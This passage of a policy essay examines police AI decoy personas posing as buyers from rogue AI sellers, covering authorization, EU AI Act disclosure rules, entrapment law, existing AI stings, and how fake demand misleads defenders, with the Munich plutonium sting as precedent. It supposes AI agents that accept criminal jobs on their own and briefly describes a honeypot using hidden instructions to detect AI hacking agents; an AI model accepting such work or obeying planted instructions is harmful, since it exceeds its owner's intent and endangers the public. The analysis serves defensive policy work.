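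Both legal protection and safeguards depend on the definition of a source. An authorization makes a source's conduct lawful, and since 2021 the act has also allowed authorizations for crimes that a source commits in the course of the work. If Anders is not a source, his operators may lack that protection when he hires someone to break into a computer. Every source also has one officer responsible for daily contact and another who oversees how the police use the source. A force that decided it didn't need an authorization for an AI would save some paperwork but lose its best evidence that it had acted properly. Until Parliament or a court settles the question, the cautious course is to authorize the responsible officer as the source and limit how many personas that officer may run.

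Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of an AI system that talks to people to ensure they know it is an AI. This duty has applied since August 2, 2026, according to *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency labelling deployer guide*. Systems that the law authorizes for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes are exempt, with safeguards for other people's rights. The 2026 amendments did not change this exemption, as shown by the text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, current as of July 27, 2026.

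Guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in July give an "AI-undercover agent" as an example of an exempt system. EU law or a member state's law must authorize the use and specify its purposes and circumstances. The law doesn't have to name a particular AI system, so an existing law on undercover policing might be enough. Other public authorities can also qualify if the law authorizes them to use such systems against crime, but private companies can't.

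The duty excludes exchanges between AI systems whose output is not meant to reach people, but a European company that wants to talk only to machines can't be sure that a forum account is run by one. When the maker of an agent can't rule out contact with people, the guidelines say it should have the agent disclose that it is an AI wherever such contact is reasonably likely. They also expect the agent to disclose whom it is acting for. Anders would catch very few sellers if he began by saying that he was an AI working for a hosting company.

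A company could use one gap in the rule, which requires no disclosure if a person properly reviews the AI's drafts and sends them as the main party to the conversation. It is not enough that a person could intervene. A stripped-down decoy could not meet this condition, but a full decoy, whose every message a person checks, probably could if that person also sends the messages. Human review, which adds $100 to the cost of each full decoy, might therefore also help a European company comply with Article 50, though not necessarily with criminal law.

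Researchers have an exemption for systems they build and use solely for scientific research. The European Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human voice. A study of how sellers respond to Anders might qualify, but it would probably stop qualifying once the researchers used his conversations to get sellers shut down. The exemption for personal, nonprofessional use covers people who use a system, but not those who make one. A volunteer group that built its own personas would probably count as a maker.

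Article 50 also requires makers of AI systems to mark generated text so that software can detect it. The police exemption covers this duty too, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* excludes output that passes only between machines with no exposure to people. But if police use an ordinary commercial model, it may still mark its text, and a seller that could read the mark could tell that Anders was AI-generated without studying his spelling. Police should test for such marks even though the law lets them leave the marks out.

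### Intelligence services

An intelligence service has more freedom than the police because it isn't trying to build a court case. In Britain, a secretary of state can authorize MI6 or GCHQ, its foreign intelligence and signals intelligence agencies, to do things abroad that would otherwise be illegal under British law. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security. In the United States, the Central Intelligence Agency has no police powers or internal security functions by law, so it would be a poor choice to run personas against a seller on a server in Ohio. Finding out what a foreign seller would accept is ordinary intelligence gathering, but secretly putting that seller out of business might count as covert action, which requires the president's written approval.

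These services would suit an operation that aims only to identify sellers. They are a poor choice if the seller may turn out to be human, because a service that wants to keep its methods secret is reluctant to explain them to a defendant's lawyer. It would also have to share its information outside the service before an exchange or hosting company could act on it.

### When entrapment matters

*Entrapment* occurs when officials induce someone to commit a crime they would not otherwise have committed. In the United States, it is a defense to criminal charges. Software can't be a defendant, so an AI seller can't claim entrapment, however hard Anders pushed it. A hosting company also doesn't have to consider entrapment before closing the seller's account. The defense matters when an operation against software leads to charges against a person.

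*Jacobson v. United States* (1992) is the American case most like a persona operation. Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, had bought two magazines of nude boys when doing so was legal. For the next 26 months, two government agencies wrote to him under the names of five invented organizations and an invented pen pal. They arrested him after he ordered an illegal magazine. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. The government had to prove that he was ready to commit the crime before it first approached him, but its two years of letters might have made him willing.

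European courts look more closely at how the police behaved. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), two undercover officers pressed a suspected small-time dealer to find them heroin. Through another man they reached Francisco Teixeira de Castro, who had no criminal record and no drugs at home, and got the heroin from someone else. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the officers had incited the offense instead of investigating it in an essentially passive way, and that his trial was unfair from the outset. It also noted that no judge had supervised the operation.

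In *R v Looseley* (2001), Britain's highest court decided two drug cases together. In one, an officer was given a man's number in a pub where police suspected dealing. He phoned the man, who readily sold him heroin, and the court let the conviction stand. In the other, officers sold a man cheap cigarettes and repeatedly asked him for heroin until he obtained some. The court held that the trial judge had been entitled to stop that prosecution. The main question is whether police gave the defendant an unexceptional opportunity to commit a crime. Police should also have a good reason to suspect the person or the place, and should not test people's virtue at random.

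Anders does poorly by these standards. He spends two weeks gaining trust and offers $15,000 for something the seller never advertised. If the account belonged to a human who sold only stolen passwords, a defense lawyer would cite *Jacobson* in the United States and *Looseley* in Britain. The prosecution's case would be stronger if the seller agreed immediately, and much weaker if he agreed only after several refusals. So the personas should ask once, at a believable price, and accept a refusal. This would also make the results easier to interpret, because agreement after ten attempts is weak evidence of what a seller would do for an ordinary client.

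An agent with a human owner is a more complicated case. If the owner told it to sell research and it accepted Anders's job by itself, its acceptance doesn't prove that the owner was willing. Without evidence about the owner, such as instructions to accept any work, prosecutors would struggle to prove that the owner intended the crime, even if the owner never claimed entrapment. If the owner read the conversation and told the agent to continue, the case would look much more like an ordinary sting.

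A seller might also hire a person, for example to collect a package. That person never spoke to a persona, but the police set the events in motion. American courts have generally been reluctant to extend the entrapment defense to people recruited by an unwitting go-between, although some might if the police had told the go-between whom to approach. *Teixeira de Castro* is more helpful to the defendant, because the applicant in that case was also at the end of a chain of introductions. Nobody knows how a court would treat a chain that includes software.

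Automation puts bystanders most at risk. A lonely or unstable forum user might see Anders's posts and offer to help, or merely try to impress him. One officer playing one buyer can notice this and back away, but thousands of personas will meet more such people, and models tend to encourage whoever they talk to, which could make things worse. If 10,000 decoys drew replies from 200 people who had never sold anything illegal, and one in twenty agreed to take part, the police would have ten new suspects who might never have offended without the operation. The software should pass any such conversation to an officer, who should usually end it.

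### Records, disclosure and foreign servers

In a prosecution, the defense will want to know exactly what Anders said and why. American prosecutors must hand over evidence that favors the defendant, and British prosecutors have a similar duty. In an entrapment case, this would include failed attempts by other personas to persuade the same person. Criminal Legal News asks whether Overwatch's message logs have digital signatures that would expose tampering, whether detectives can leave out parts of a conversation, and whether police will admit that an AI produced a lead. It compares such concealment to the case of a Florida department that hid its use of a phone-tracking device.

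Software can keep a complete log much more easily than an officer who takes notes after a meeting. Besides the messages, the police should keep each persona's instructions, the model's version, every draft that the filter blocked and every change a reviewer made. An open-weight model has an advantage here because the police can store the exact model for the trial, whereas a company may change or withdraw a hosted one.

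Someone still has to answer questions about the log. "The software does not testify," Eric Atstupenas, general counsel to the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, told police chiefs in a talk covered in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026). Discussing reports that officers write with AI, he described how an officer stops reading carefully after dozens of accurate drafts and then has to defend under oath a statement the software made up. Reviewers of personas would have the same problem. An officer who approved a hundred of Anders's replies at one minute each would struggle to explain why Anders raised his offer in the ninety-third.

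Disclosure can also harm the rest of the operation. The defense could learn how the personas work, and some of that might become public at trial. If all the personas shared one set of instructions, prosecuting a single human seller could expose every other decoy. Judges can restrict who sees sensitive police methods, but police can't count on it. This is another reason to divide personas into groups that share nothing, and to decide before the operation starts whether a minor human seller would be worth a trial.

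The seller's server will often be in another country, and police may not know which. When DEA informants went to meet Viktor Bout, the agency needed cooperation from each country they visited. But a persona can write to a server in any country without the authorities there knowing. The main treaty on cybercrime, the Budapest Convention, lets police read public data abroad without asking the other country's permission, and obtain private data with the consent of someone who can lawfully disclose it. The treaty does not give police general permission to run undercover conversations in another country, and states differ on whether they would object.

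The EU's exemption from disclosure depends on EU or national law, so an American sheriff's approval would not by itself satisfy it if a persona talked to a person in Germany. Joint operations would be safer. Police who want a foreign hosting company to act on a transcript will need help from the local authorities anyway, and they are more likely to get it if those authorities knew about Anders in advance.

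### AI decoys that police already use

Police have begun to use AI in undercover work to catch adults who seek sex with children. Bot Mutiny reports that the officer in the Michigan sting used the name "Caleb" on the dating app Taimi and listed no age. According to the officer's affidavit, the man who wrote to Caleb expressed sexual interest after Caleb said he was 15, then made plans to drive to meet him. No court had ruled on these allegations at the time of the report. If the affidavit is accurate, entrapment is hard to argue because the man started the conversation and continued after learning Caleb's stated age.

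*Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* describes Connecticut investigations in which, as in Michigan, AI supplied only a face and an officer remained responsible for the undercover work. Neither practice therefore shows how courts would treat a model that conducts the conversation itself.

Overwatch comes closer to an automated undercover officer, and it has drawn the strongest objections. 404 Media found that Overwatch's makers offered it for use on "college protesters" and "radicalized" activists as well as suspected traffickers. *Police use AI bots to pose as trafficking victims online*, which draws on that reporting, says that Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected on the basis of protesters' First Amendment rights. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and assembly, and people may avoid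 a protest or political discussion if they think a friendly stranger there works for the police.

Pinal County, Arizona, said its detectives were pursuing leads from the system. Mike McGraw, a co-founder of Massive Blue, refused to tell 404 Media how Overwatch worked or who used it. In a statement in The Blaze's *New AI policing program could entrap innocent Americans*, he said that disclosing proprietary information could endanger investigations and victims. His answer is reasonable for one open case, but it doesn't explain why anti-trafficking software needs a protester persona.

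The Blaze's column also objects that police can use these personas without a warrant. American courts have long allowed that, because someone who confides in a false friend takes the risk that the friend will report it. First Amendment claims are also difficult, because the Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) that people can't sue merely because the existence of a government surveillance program discourages them from speaking. They have to show a specific harm, which is hard if they never learn they were talking to a persona. The objection is therefore more likely to persuade lawmakers and police chiefs than judges. The FBI's guidelines already treat an investigation of a political or religious organization as a sensitive circumstance that needs committee review, and a county force could adopt the same rule.

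Anders's request for help with a massacre wouldn't monitor anyone's politics, but the work of making him believable could. A persona with a political grievance and a year of forum posts would have spent that year among people who share the grievance, nearly all of whom have done nothing illegal. They would be talking to a police AI without knowing it, and police would have their replies on file. Police could reduce the intrusion by giving Anders a private grudge, such as the one against his former employer, building his history in discussions about software or prices, and deleting what other people wrote to him unless it concerns a crime.

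## How fake demand misleads other defenders

The police who run Anders know that he is fictional, but a security company monitoring the same forum, a foreign police force and the exchange that handles his payment do not. These three want to find real mass-casualty clients and judge how many there are, and they would count Anders as one.

Suppose five real clients ask for help in a year while police run 500 decoys, and every request triggers one alert at a monitoring company. Only 5 of the 505 alerts, or about 1%, are real. If an analyst needs four hours per alert, checking them all takes about 2,000 hours, a year's work for one person. If the company can remove 95% of the decoys by comparing its alerts with a shared register, 25 decoys remain alongside the 5 real requests. Only one in six of the remaining alerts is real, but checking all 30 takes just 120 hours.

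With five real clients, it takes 45 decoys to deter the established seller and 10,000 to deter the easily replaced copies. The table repeats the calculation for both numbers.

| Decoys | Real share of alerts, no register | Real share if a register removes 95% of decoys | Removal needed for half the alerts to be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10% | 69% | 89% |
| 500 | 1% | 17% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 1% | 99.95% |

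Even with the register, 10,000 decoys leave the company in the same position as 500 decoys would without it. The problem is therefore worst for operations against cheap copies.

### What decoys do to each signal

The simplest signal of demand is a count of requests, which depends on what the analyst includes. *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026), from the cryptocurrency-tracing firm TRM Labs, reports that mentions of AI in scam reports have risen about 25-fold since 2022. Reports in which AI was part of the scam rose only about 13-fold. The rest of the increase came from victims who had used tools like ChatGPT to look into a scam. TRM Labs could separate the two groups because the reports described different uses of AI. An analyst can't separate Anders's request from real ones because it is written to look like them. If fake requests raise the yearly count from five to 505, demand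 seems to rise about a hundredfold, then collapse when the operation ends.

Prices are unreliable even without decoys. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a security company's survey of AI tools sold to criminals, calls the prices it found "indicative, not definitive" because takedowns, fraud and rebranding keep changing them. If 500 decoys offer $15,000 each, the median offer is $15,000 no matter what the five real clients can afford. An average is even easier to distort, because one decoy with a very high offer could shift it. TRM Labs warns of a similar distortion in reported losses to AI scams. They rose about 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but the starting figure was tiny and a single very large report swung the result.

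Even payments can mislead defenders, because a public blockchain shows that a transfer happened but not who paid or why. Suppose 1,000 decoys each pay a $5,000 deposit and five real clients each pay $15,000. Police money then makes up 98.5% of the $5.075 million that sellers receive for this work, and a company that has identified the sellers' wallets would report a market worth millions. It might also label the police wallets as belonging to terrorists. Exchanges could then freeze them, and investigators elsewhere might waste months looking into anyone else those wallets had paid.

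Informants' tips can make the error look confirmed. An informant who tells a second police force about Anders is honest but wrong. If the monitoring company and the exchange also report him, that force has three sources that seem to confirm one another, although all three saw the same persona. Suppose one report multiplies the odds that a client is real by five. An analyst who treats the three reports as independent would multiply the odds by 125, when the second and third should add almost nothing.

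The last signal comes from *honeypots*, systems that look vulnerable and record whoever attacks them. Reworr and Volkov, researchers at the nonprofit Palisade Research, built one to find AI agents that hack computers. It contained hidden instructions that a language model would tend to follow but a simple script would ignore, and it measured how quickly visitors replied. In three months it recorded more than eight million attempted attacks but only eight possible AI agents. A single research group testing its own agent on the open internet could account for most of those eight, and the log records a visitor's commands and address but not its purpose. Any of the honeypot's own test runs left in the data would distort the count just as much.

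Decoys would cause the same problem for a honeypot that poses as a rogue seller to attract real clients. Police personas would also find the honeypot, and the two AI models could then negotiate for weeks, with each side recording the other as a dangerous criminal.

### The Munich plutonium affair

Undercover buyers have already made one market harder to understand. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, people stole uranium and other radioactive material from poorly guarded sites, and middlemen carried it west in search of customers. They seem to have found "security services and journalists posing as buyers" instead, according to Zaitseva's *Organized Crime, Terrorism and Nuclear Trafficking* (2007).

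In the spring of 1994, a group in Madrid was discussing a plutonium deal. The German Bundestag's final inquiry report, *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des 1. Untersuchungsausschusses nach Artikel 44 des Grundgesetzes* (1998), lists five participants in a June 9 meeting at a hotel there. Two of them, code-named Roberto and Rafa, were informants. Rafa worked for the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. Roberto worked for both the BND and the BKA, the federal criminal police, so both agencies learned of the deal from the same man.

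In July, members of the group gave a sample to a Bavarian undercover officer in Munich, and police let them go. On August 10, 363 grams of plutonium arrived at Munich airport on a Lufthansa flight from Moscow. Police arrested a Colombian and two Spaniards, according to Frontline's *Munich*.

Officials and reporters treated the seizure as evidence about the market. The Independent reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency was "alarmed" by the quality of the smuggled material. The German government told the Bundestag that it saw a worrying increase in the threat. According to FECL's *Operation Hades*, German authorities presented the arrests as proof of an international network with possible buyers among terrorists and dictatorships. Bernd Schmidbauer, the minister who coordinated the intelligence services, suggested North Korea as a possible buyer. A few weeks later, somebody offered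 plutonium to police posing as buyers, and the Los Angeles Times' *German Undercover Police Are Offered Plutonium* (1994) described the offer as possibly the fifth smuggling case in five months.

In April 1995, the magazine Der Spiegel accused the BND of setting up the deal by telling criminals in Spain that a group of buyers wanted weapons-grade plutonium delivered to Munich, according to RFE/RL's summary. Officials said agents had only heard about a coming delivery and passed the information on. The Munich court that convicted the three men found that undercover agents had intensively steered the crime, according to the Bavarian parliament's inquiry report, *Schlußbericht des Untersuchungsausschusses* (1997). A court in Landshut found that an undercover officer in another uranium case that summer had pressed hard for highly enriched material. Frontline notes that the same man played the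 buyer in both cases. Prosecutors in Augsburg later concluded that none of the officials or informants under suspicion had committed a crime, Jungle World reported.

The plutonium in the BND's sting was real, even though the buyer was invented. Williams and Woessner (1996), in *The Real Threat of Nuclear Smuggling*, argue that the quarrel over the BND's conduct obscured this point, since three amateurs with money problems had obtained a significant amount of high-grade material. According to Zaitseva (2002), in *Illicit Trafficking in the Southern Tier and Turkey since 1999*, the German stings also forced Russia to admit that material was leaking from its facilities, which it had denied for years. The stings were therefore good evidence about supply but very poor evidence about demand. Decoys would have the same strength and weakness, because Anders can show that a seller is willing to help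 him, but not that anybody like him exists.

### A market with sellers and no buyers

Even counts of smuggling cases varied widely by source. For 1994, German authorities reported 267 incidents in Germany, while the IAEA later listed 91 worldwide and a Stanford University database listed 54 in Europe. The German figures, which Williams and Woessner cite, include fake offers. Statewatch's *Germany* shows how common fake offers were in the state of Rhineland-Palatinate, where only two of 20 offers of supposed nuclear material between 1992 and mid-1994 led to the seizure of anything radioactive. The radioactive material seized was natural uranium.

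In *Nuclear Smuggling and International Terrorism*, a 2002 report for the Congressional Research Service, the consultant Rensselaer Lee looked for buyers of smuggled nuclear material. Of the 426 cases that the IAEA recorded from 1993 to 2001, only 17 involved more than microscopic amounts of material usable in weapons, and German stings had produced some of those. Money rarely changed hands. Lee describes chains of petty traders stretching out from the source in search of customers, with genuine buyers "conspicuously absent."

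Lyudmila Zaitseva, who worked with the Stanford database, reached a similar conclusion. She examined 40 cases between 2001 and 2005 that seemed to involve organized crime. In more than 80% of them, she could not determine the material's destination or final user, and police never identified or caught a final user in any of the 40. Zaitseva thinks many of these users never existed. Groups often sold the material to one another at rising prices, and whoever held it last lost money. Undercover officers therefore weren't the only source of false demand, because traders who bought only to resell also looked like customers.

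Other researchers replied that the real buyers were out of sight. Williams and Woessner compare nuclear smuggling to drug smuggling, in which police seize at most 40% of what enters the United States, and call it foolish to think that police were stopping more than 80% of the nuclear trade. Lee also considers it possible that professionals whom the police never meet run a "shadow market". NTI's *Illicit Trafficking* points out that authorities almost always detect smuggling while a supplier still has the material, so they learn little about demand. Stings inevitably have this problem because a police officer plays the buyer, so the case file can't include a real one.

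There is also some direct evidence of real demand. In *Nuclear Smuggling Chains*, Zaitseva and Hand (2003) studied 700 incidents and agree that suppliers drove the visible market, but they list states and groups that tried to buy. A defector from al-Qaeda described helping to arrange a $1.5 million uranium purchase in Sudan. In 2001, Moscow police seized a $250,000 down payment for radioactive cesium and said that the buyers came from a Middle Eastern country. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard professor who had studied the security of Russia's nuclear material for the US government, was still worried about smugglers "apparently making connections with real buyers" when The Moscow Times quoted him in *Nuclear Black Market With Suspected Russian Links Seeks Islamic State Extremists* (2015), an article about the Moldovan stings. Those stings had no real buyers, so the arrests are not evidence for his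 view.

A few real buyers probably existed among a much larger number of sellers and impostors, but the data aren't enough to determine how many. Reported smuggling incidents in Europe fell from 54 in 1994 to 23 in 1996, and Zaitseva offers two explanations that fit equally well. The stings may have broken up a market, or the smugglers may have discovered that there had never been one.

Later counts also had problems. Cases in Turkey, the Caucasus and Central Asia rose from four in 1998 to 16 in 1999, partly because border posts had new radiation detectors. In Turkey, police and intelligence work produced 25 of the 27 seizures between 1993 and 2002. Detectors then produced 47 of the next 48, mostly from contaminated scrap metal.

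Laboratory tests of the material researchers had exposed most of the false sellers in Rhineland-Palatinate. But a request to a rogue AI seller for help with mass murder leaves only text and perhaps a payment, so the count of real clients would be harder to correct afterward unless the people who ran the decoys kept a complete list of them and eventually shared it.

### Stings that create supply

Fake demand can also change the market itself. *Sting Operations* (Newman, 2007), a guide for American police funded by the US Justice Department, reviews the effects of stings on crime. Where researchers collected data, the targeted crime usually fell, but for three months to a year at best. In most cases police had used other measures at the same time, so the stings may not have caused the drop. The online version at the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds that a number of well-conducted studies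 found that stings may increase crime.

A fake shop that buys stolen goods gives thieves a convenient customer who pays cash, so stealing becomes more profitable until the arrests begin. Robert Langworthy's 1989 evaluation of such an operation in Birmingham, Alabama, one of the studies Newman lists, found signs that car thefts rose while it was running. The effect was clearer in Milwaukee, where federal agents running a fake shop around 2012 paid so much for guns that some people bought them at ordinary stores and resold them to the agents for a profit. The operation itself created those sales, so they were not a sample of the existing illegal trade.

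Sellers can be misled about demand without meeting a buyer. Leonid Smirnov, a technician at a Russian nuclear plant, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992, a little at a time, because he wanted a new stove and refrigerator. Zaitseva and Hand report that he and many other thieves got the idea from news coverage, which often exaggerated the material's value. The Bavarian inquiry's mandate refers to a statement of creditworthiness for 276 million marks that officials provided for an undercover officer. A seller who saw that document, or read about it later, would have badly overestimated the price.

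An AI seller could respond to such signals faster than a thief can. Five hundred requests at $15,000 each add up to $7.5 million of apparent demand. A seller that believed the demand was real might collect research and stolen access to suppliers in advance, and its next real client would then get faster service. Some sellers might suspect the requests and stay away, but a seller that hasn't heard about decoys has no reason to, and new sellers are the most likely not to have heard.

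A decoy is less likely to mislead other defenders if it contacts sellers privately than if it posts a public request. In the 40 cases from 2001 to 2005, Zaitseva found several stings but none that seemed to have provoked the crime. Police had acted on tips that somebody was already offering material, and she considers such operations effective. The equivalent here would be a private message to a seller that already advertises dangerous work. It would add nothing to public counts and give other sellers no false idea of demand. However, a public request that waits for offers is easier to justify under the FBI's guidelines, so lawyers would prefer public requests while analysts would prefer private messages. The best compromise may be to approach only sellers whose advertisements already go beyond ordinary hacking.

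### How to warn other defenders

*Deconfliction* means checking between agencies that their undercover operations are not targeting one another. In Detroit in 2017, police officers mistook undercover officers from another precinct for real drug dealers, and the two teams fought. To prevent such clashes, American police enter the time and place of a planned operation into systems such as RISSafe, which warn both teams if their operations are close together. But personas have no location, so a system for them would have to compare forum accounts, wallets and the sellers they plan to approach.

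Such a check also doesn't let one agency stop another. With the BND's help, the Bavarian police lured the plutonium sellers from Spain to Germany. The Bavarian parliament asked whether Bavarian officials knew that the BKA and Frankfurt prosecutors had refused to do this, and why nobody had warned the Russian security services that material might be on its way from Moscow. Even with a better database, agencies will sometimes keep an operation from one another because they expect an objection or a leak.

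A *confidential register* goes further by listing every persona's accounts and wallets, so that others can remove them from their alerts. Giving more organizations access makes the register more useful but also more likely to leak. If each organization has a 1% chance per year of leaking the list, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 5% with five organizations and 33% with 40. A leak would be worse than never having run the decoys, because a seller with 500 decoys among its 505 clients could use the list to identify the five real ones.

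Storing only scrambled versions of the account names wouldn't prevent this, because the names are public on the forum and a thief could scramble them all the same way and look for matches. It would be safer for one agency to keep the list and answer yes or no about one account at a time. The agency would also need to record who asked and limit the number of questions, since somebody with access could otherwise ask about every account on the forum. A corrupt official at the agency could still leak the list. Carl Force, a US drug agent who worked undercover on the online drug market Silk Road, secretly sold information about the investigation to the man who ran the site.

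A register can also hide a real client, because criminals buy and steal forum accounts and a real client might end up with one that a persona once used. If the register had a 10% chance of wrongly removing each real client, there would be a 41% chance that it removed at least one of the five. Police should therefore delete an account from the register as soon as they lose control of it, and an analyst who sees something alarming should ask a person at the agency instead of relying on an automatic confirmation that the account belongs to a persona.

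*Hidden marks* avoid the need for a list. The persona's software could slightly favor certain words according to a secret key, so that anyone with the key could test whether a message came from a decoy. The mark would remain when somebody copied the text to another forum. But a short message contains too few words for a reliable test, and translation or rewriting in forum slang could erase the pattern. If defenders could identify 80% of the 500 decoys this way, 100 would remain and only about 5% of alerts would be real. A leaked key would be as damaging as a leaked register, and police couldn't limit the damage by changing the key, since old messages would still carry the old mark. A seller might also notice the pattern without the key by comparing messages from many clients. Using a different key for each group of decoys would reduce both risks, but every defender would need many keys.

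*Limits on volume* are the only remedy that doesn't create a secret to steal. Police could cap the number of decoys on each forum. In the example, a cap of 45 would keep the real share at 10%, but that is far too low to deter cheap copies, and police would have to guess the number of real clients to set it. Each agency would also need to know about the others, because ten agencies with 50 decoys each still produce 500. Police could instead run decoys only in certain months so that analysts could ignore those months, but if they announced the months in advance, sellers would know when to be careful.

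With *delayed disclosure*, police publish the number of decoys after the operation, and researchers correct their counts. If police give only totals for each forum and year, no persona is exposed. But the corrections may come too late to matter. The two German inquiries published their reports in 1997 and 1998, more than three years after the arrests, under pressure from politicians. By then, FECL argues, the plutonium had already influenced the 1994 election campaign, in which the governing conservatives ran on being tough on crime and won.

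Police also have a reason to delay disclosing their decoys if a high count of apparent clients helps them get money for more. Whoever approves the operation could help by setting a fixed deadline for disclosure. Sellers might still infer from exact figures how small the operation was, so rounded figures would be safer.

The most practical arrangement would probably be for one agency to keep a register, answer individual questions about it, and publish rounded totals every year. This would help trusted companies and police forces, but independent researchers would have to work with wrong numbers until the totals came out.

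### When the confusion is worth it

Supporters of decoys could reply that decoys are meant to confuse the market, and that this may be worth misleading a few analysts. The nuclear cases give this reply some support. Zaitseva thinks the German stings may have discouraged petty traffickers, either because they feared undercover agents or because the press had convinced them that Europe had no market.

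Whether the decoys do only a little harm depends on how many real clients other defenders would otherwise have caught. Suppose analysts can check 50 alerts a year, and checking an alert from a real client always stops that client. Without decoys, the analysts stop every real client whose request they can see, and sellers serve all the others. With 500 decoys and no register, the analysts can check only about a tenth of the alerts, so they miss most of the real clients they could have stopped. Those clients still have to find a seller that the stings haven't deterred.

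If the decoys lead sellers to turn away 80% of real clients, they do more good than harm as long as analysts would have seen less than about 82% of the real requests. If sellers turn away only 20%, that limit falls to about 22%. The lower rate may be more realistic, because a client can keep asking until a reckless seller accepts. But a careful client would write to sellers privately, where outside analysts see little. The confusion is therefore easier to defend when business happens in private messages than when it happens on open forums that companies and police already watch closely.

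Defenders can avoid this trade-off if the register works. With 95% of the decoys removed from their queue, the analysts have 30 alerts left and can check them all, while the sellers still face all 500 decoys.
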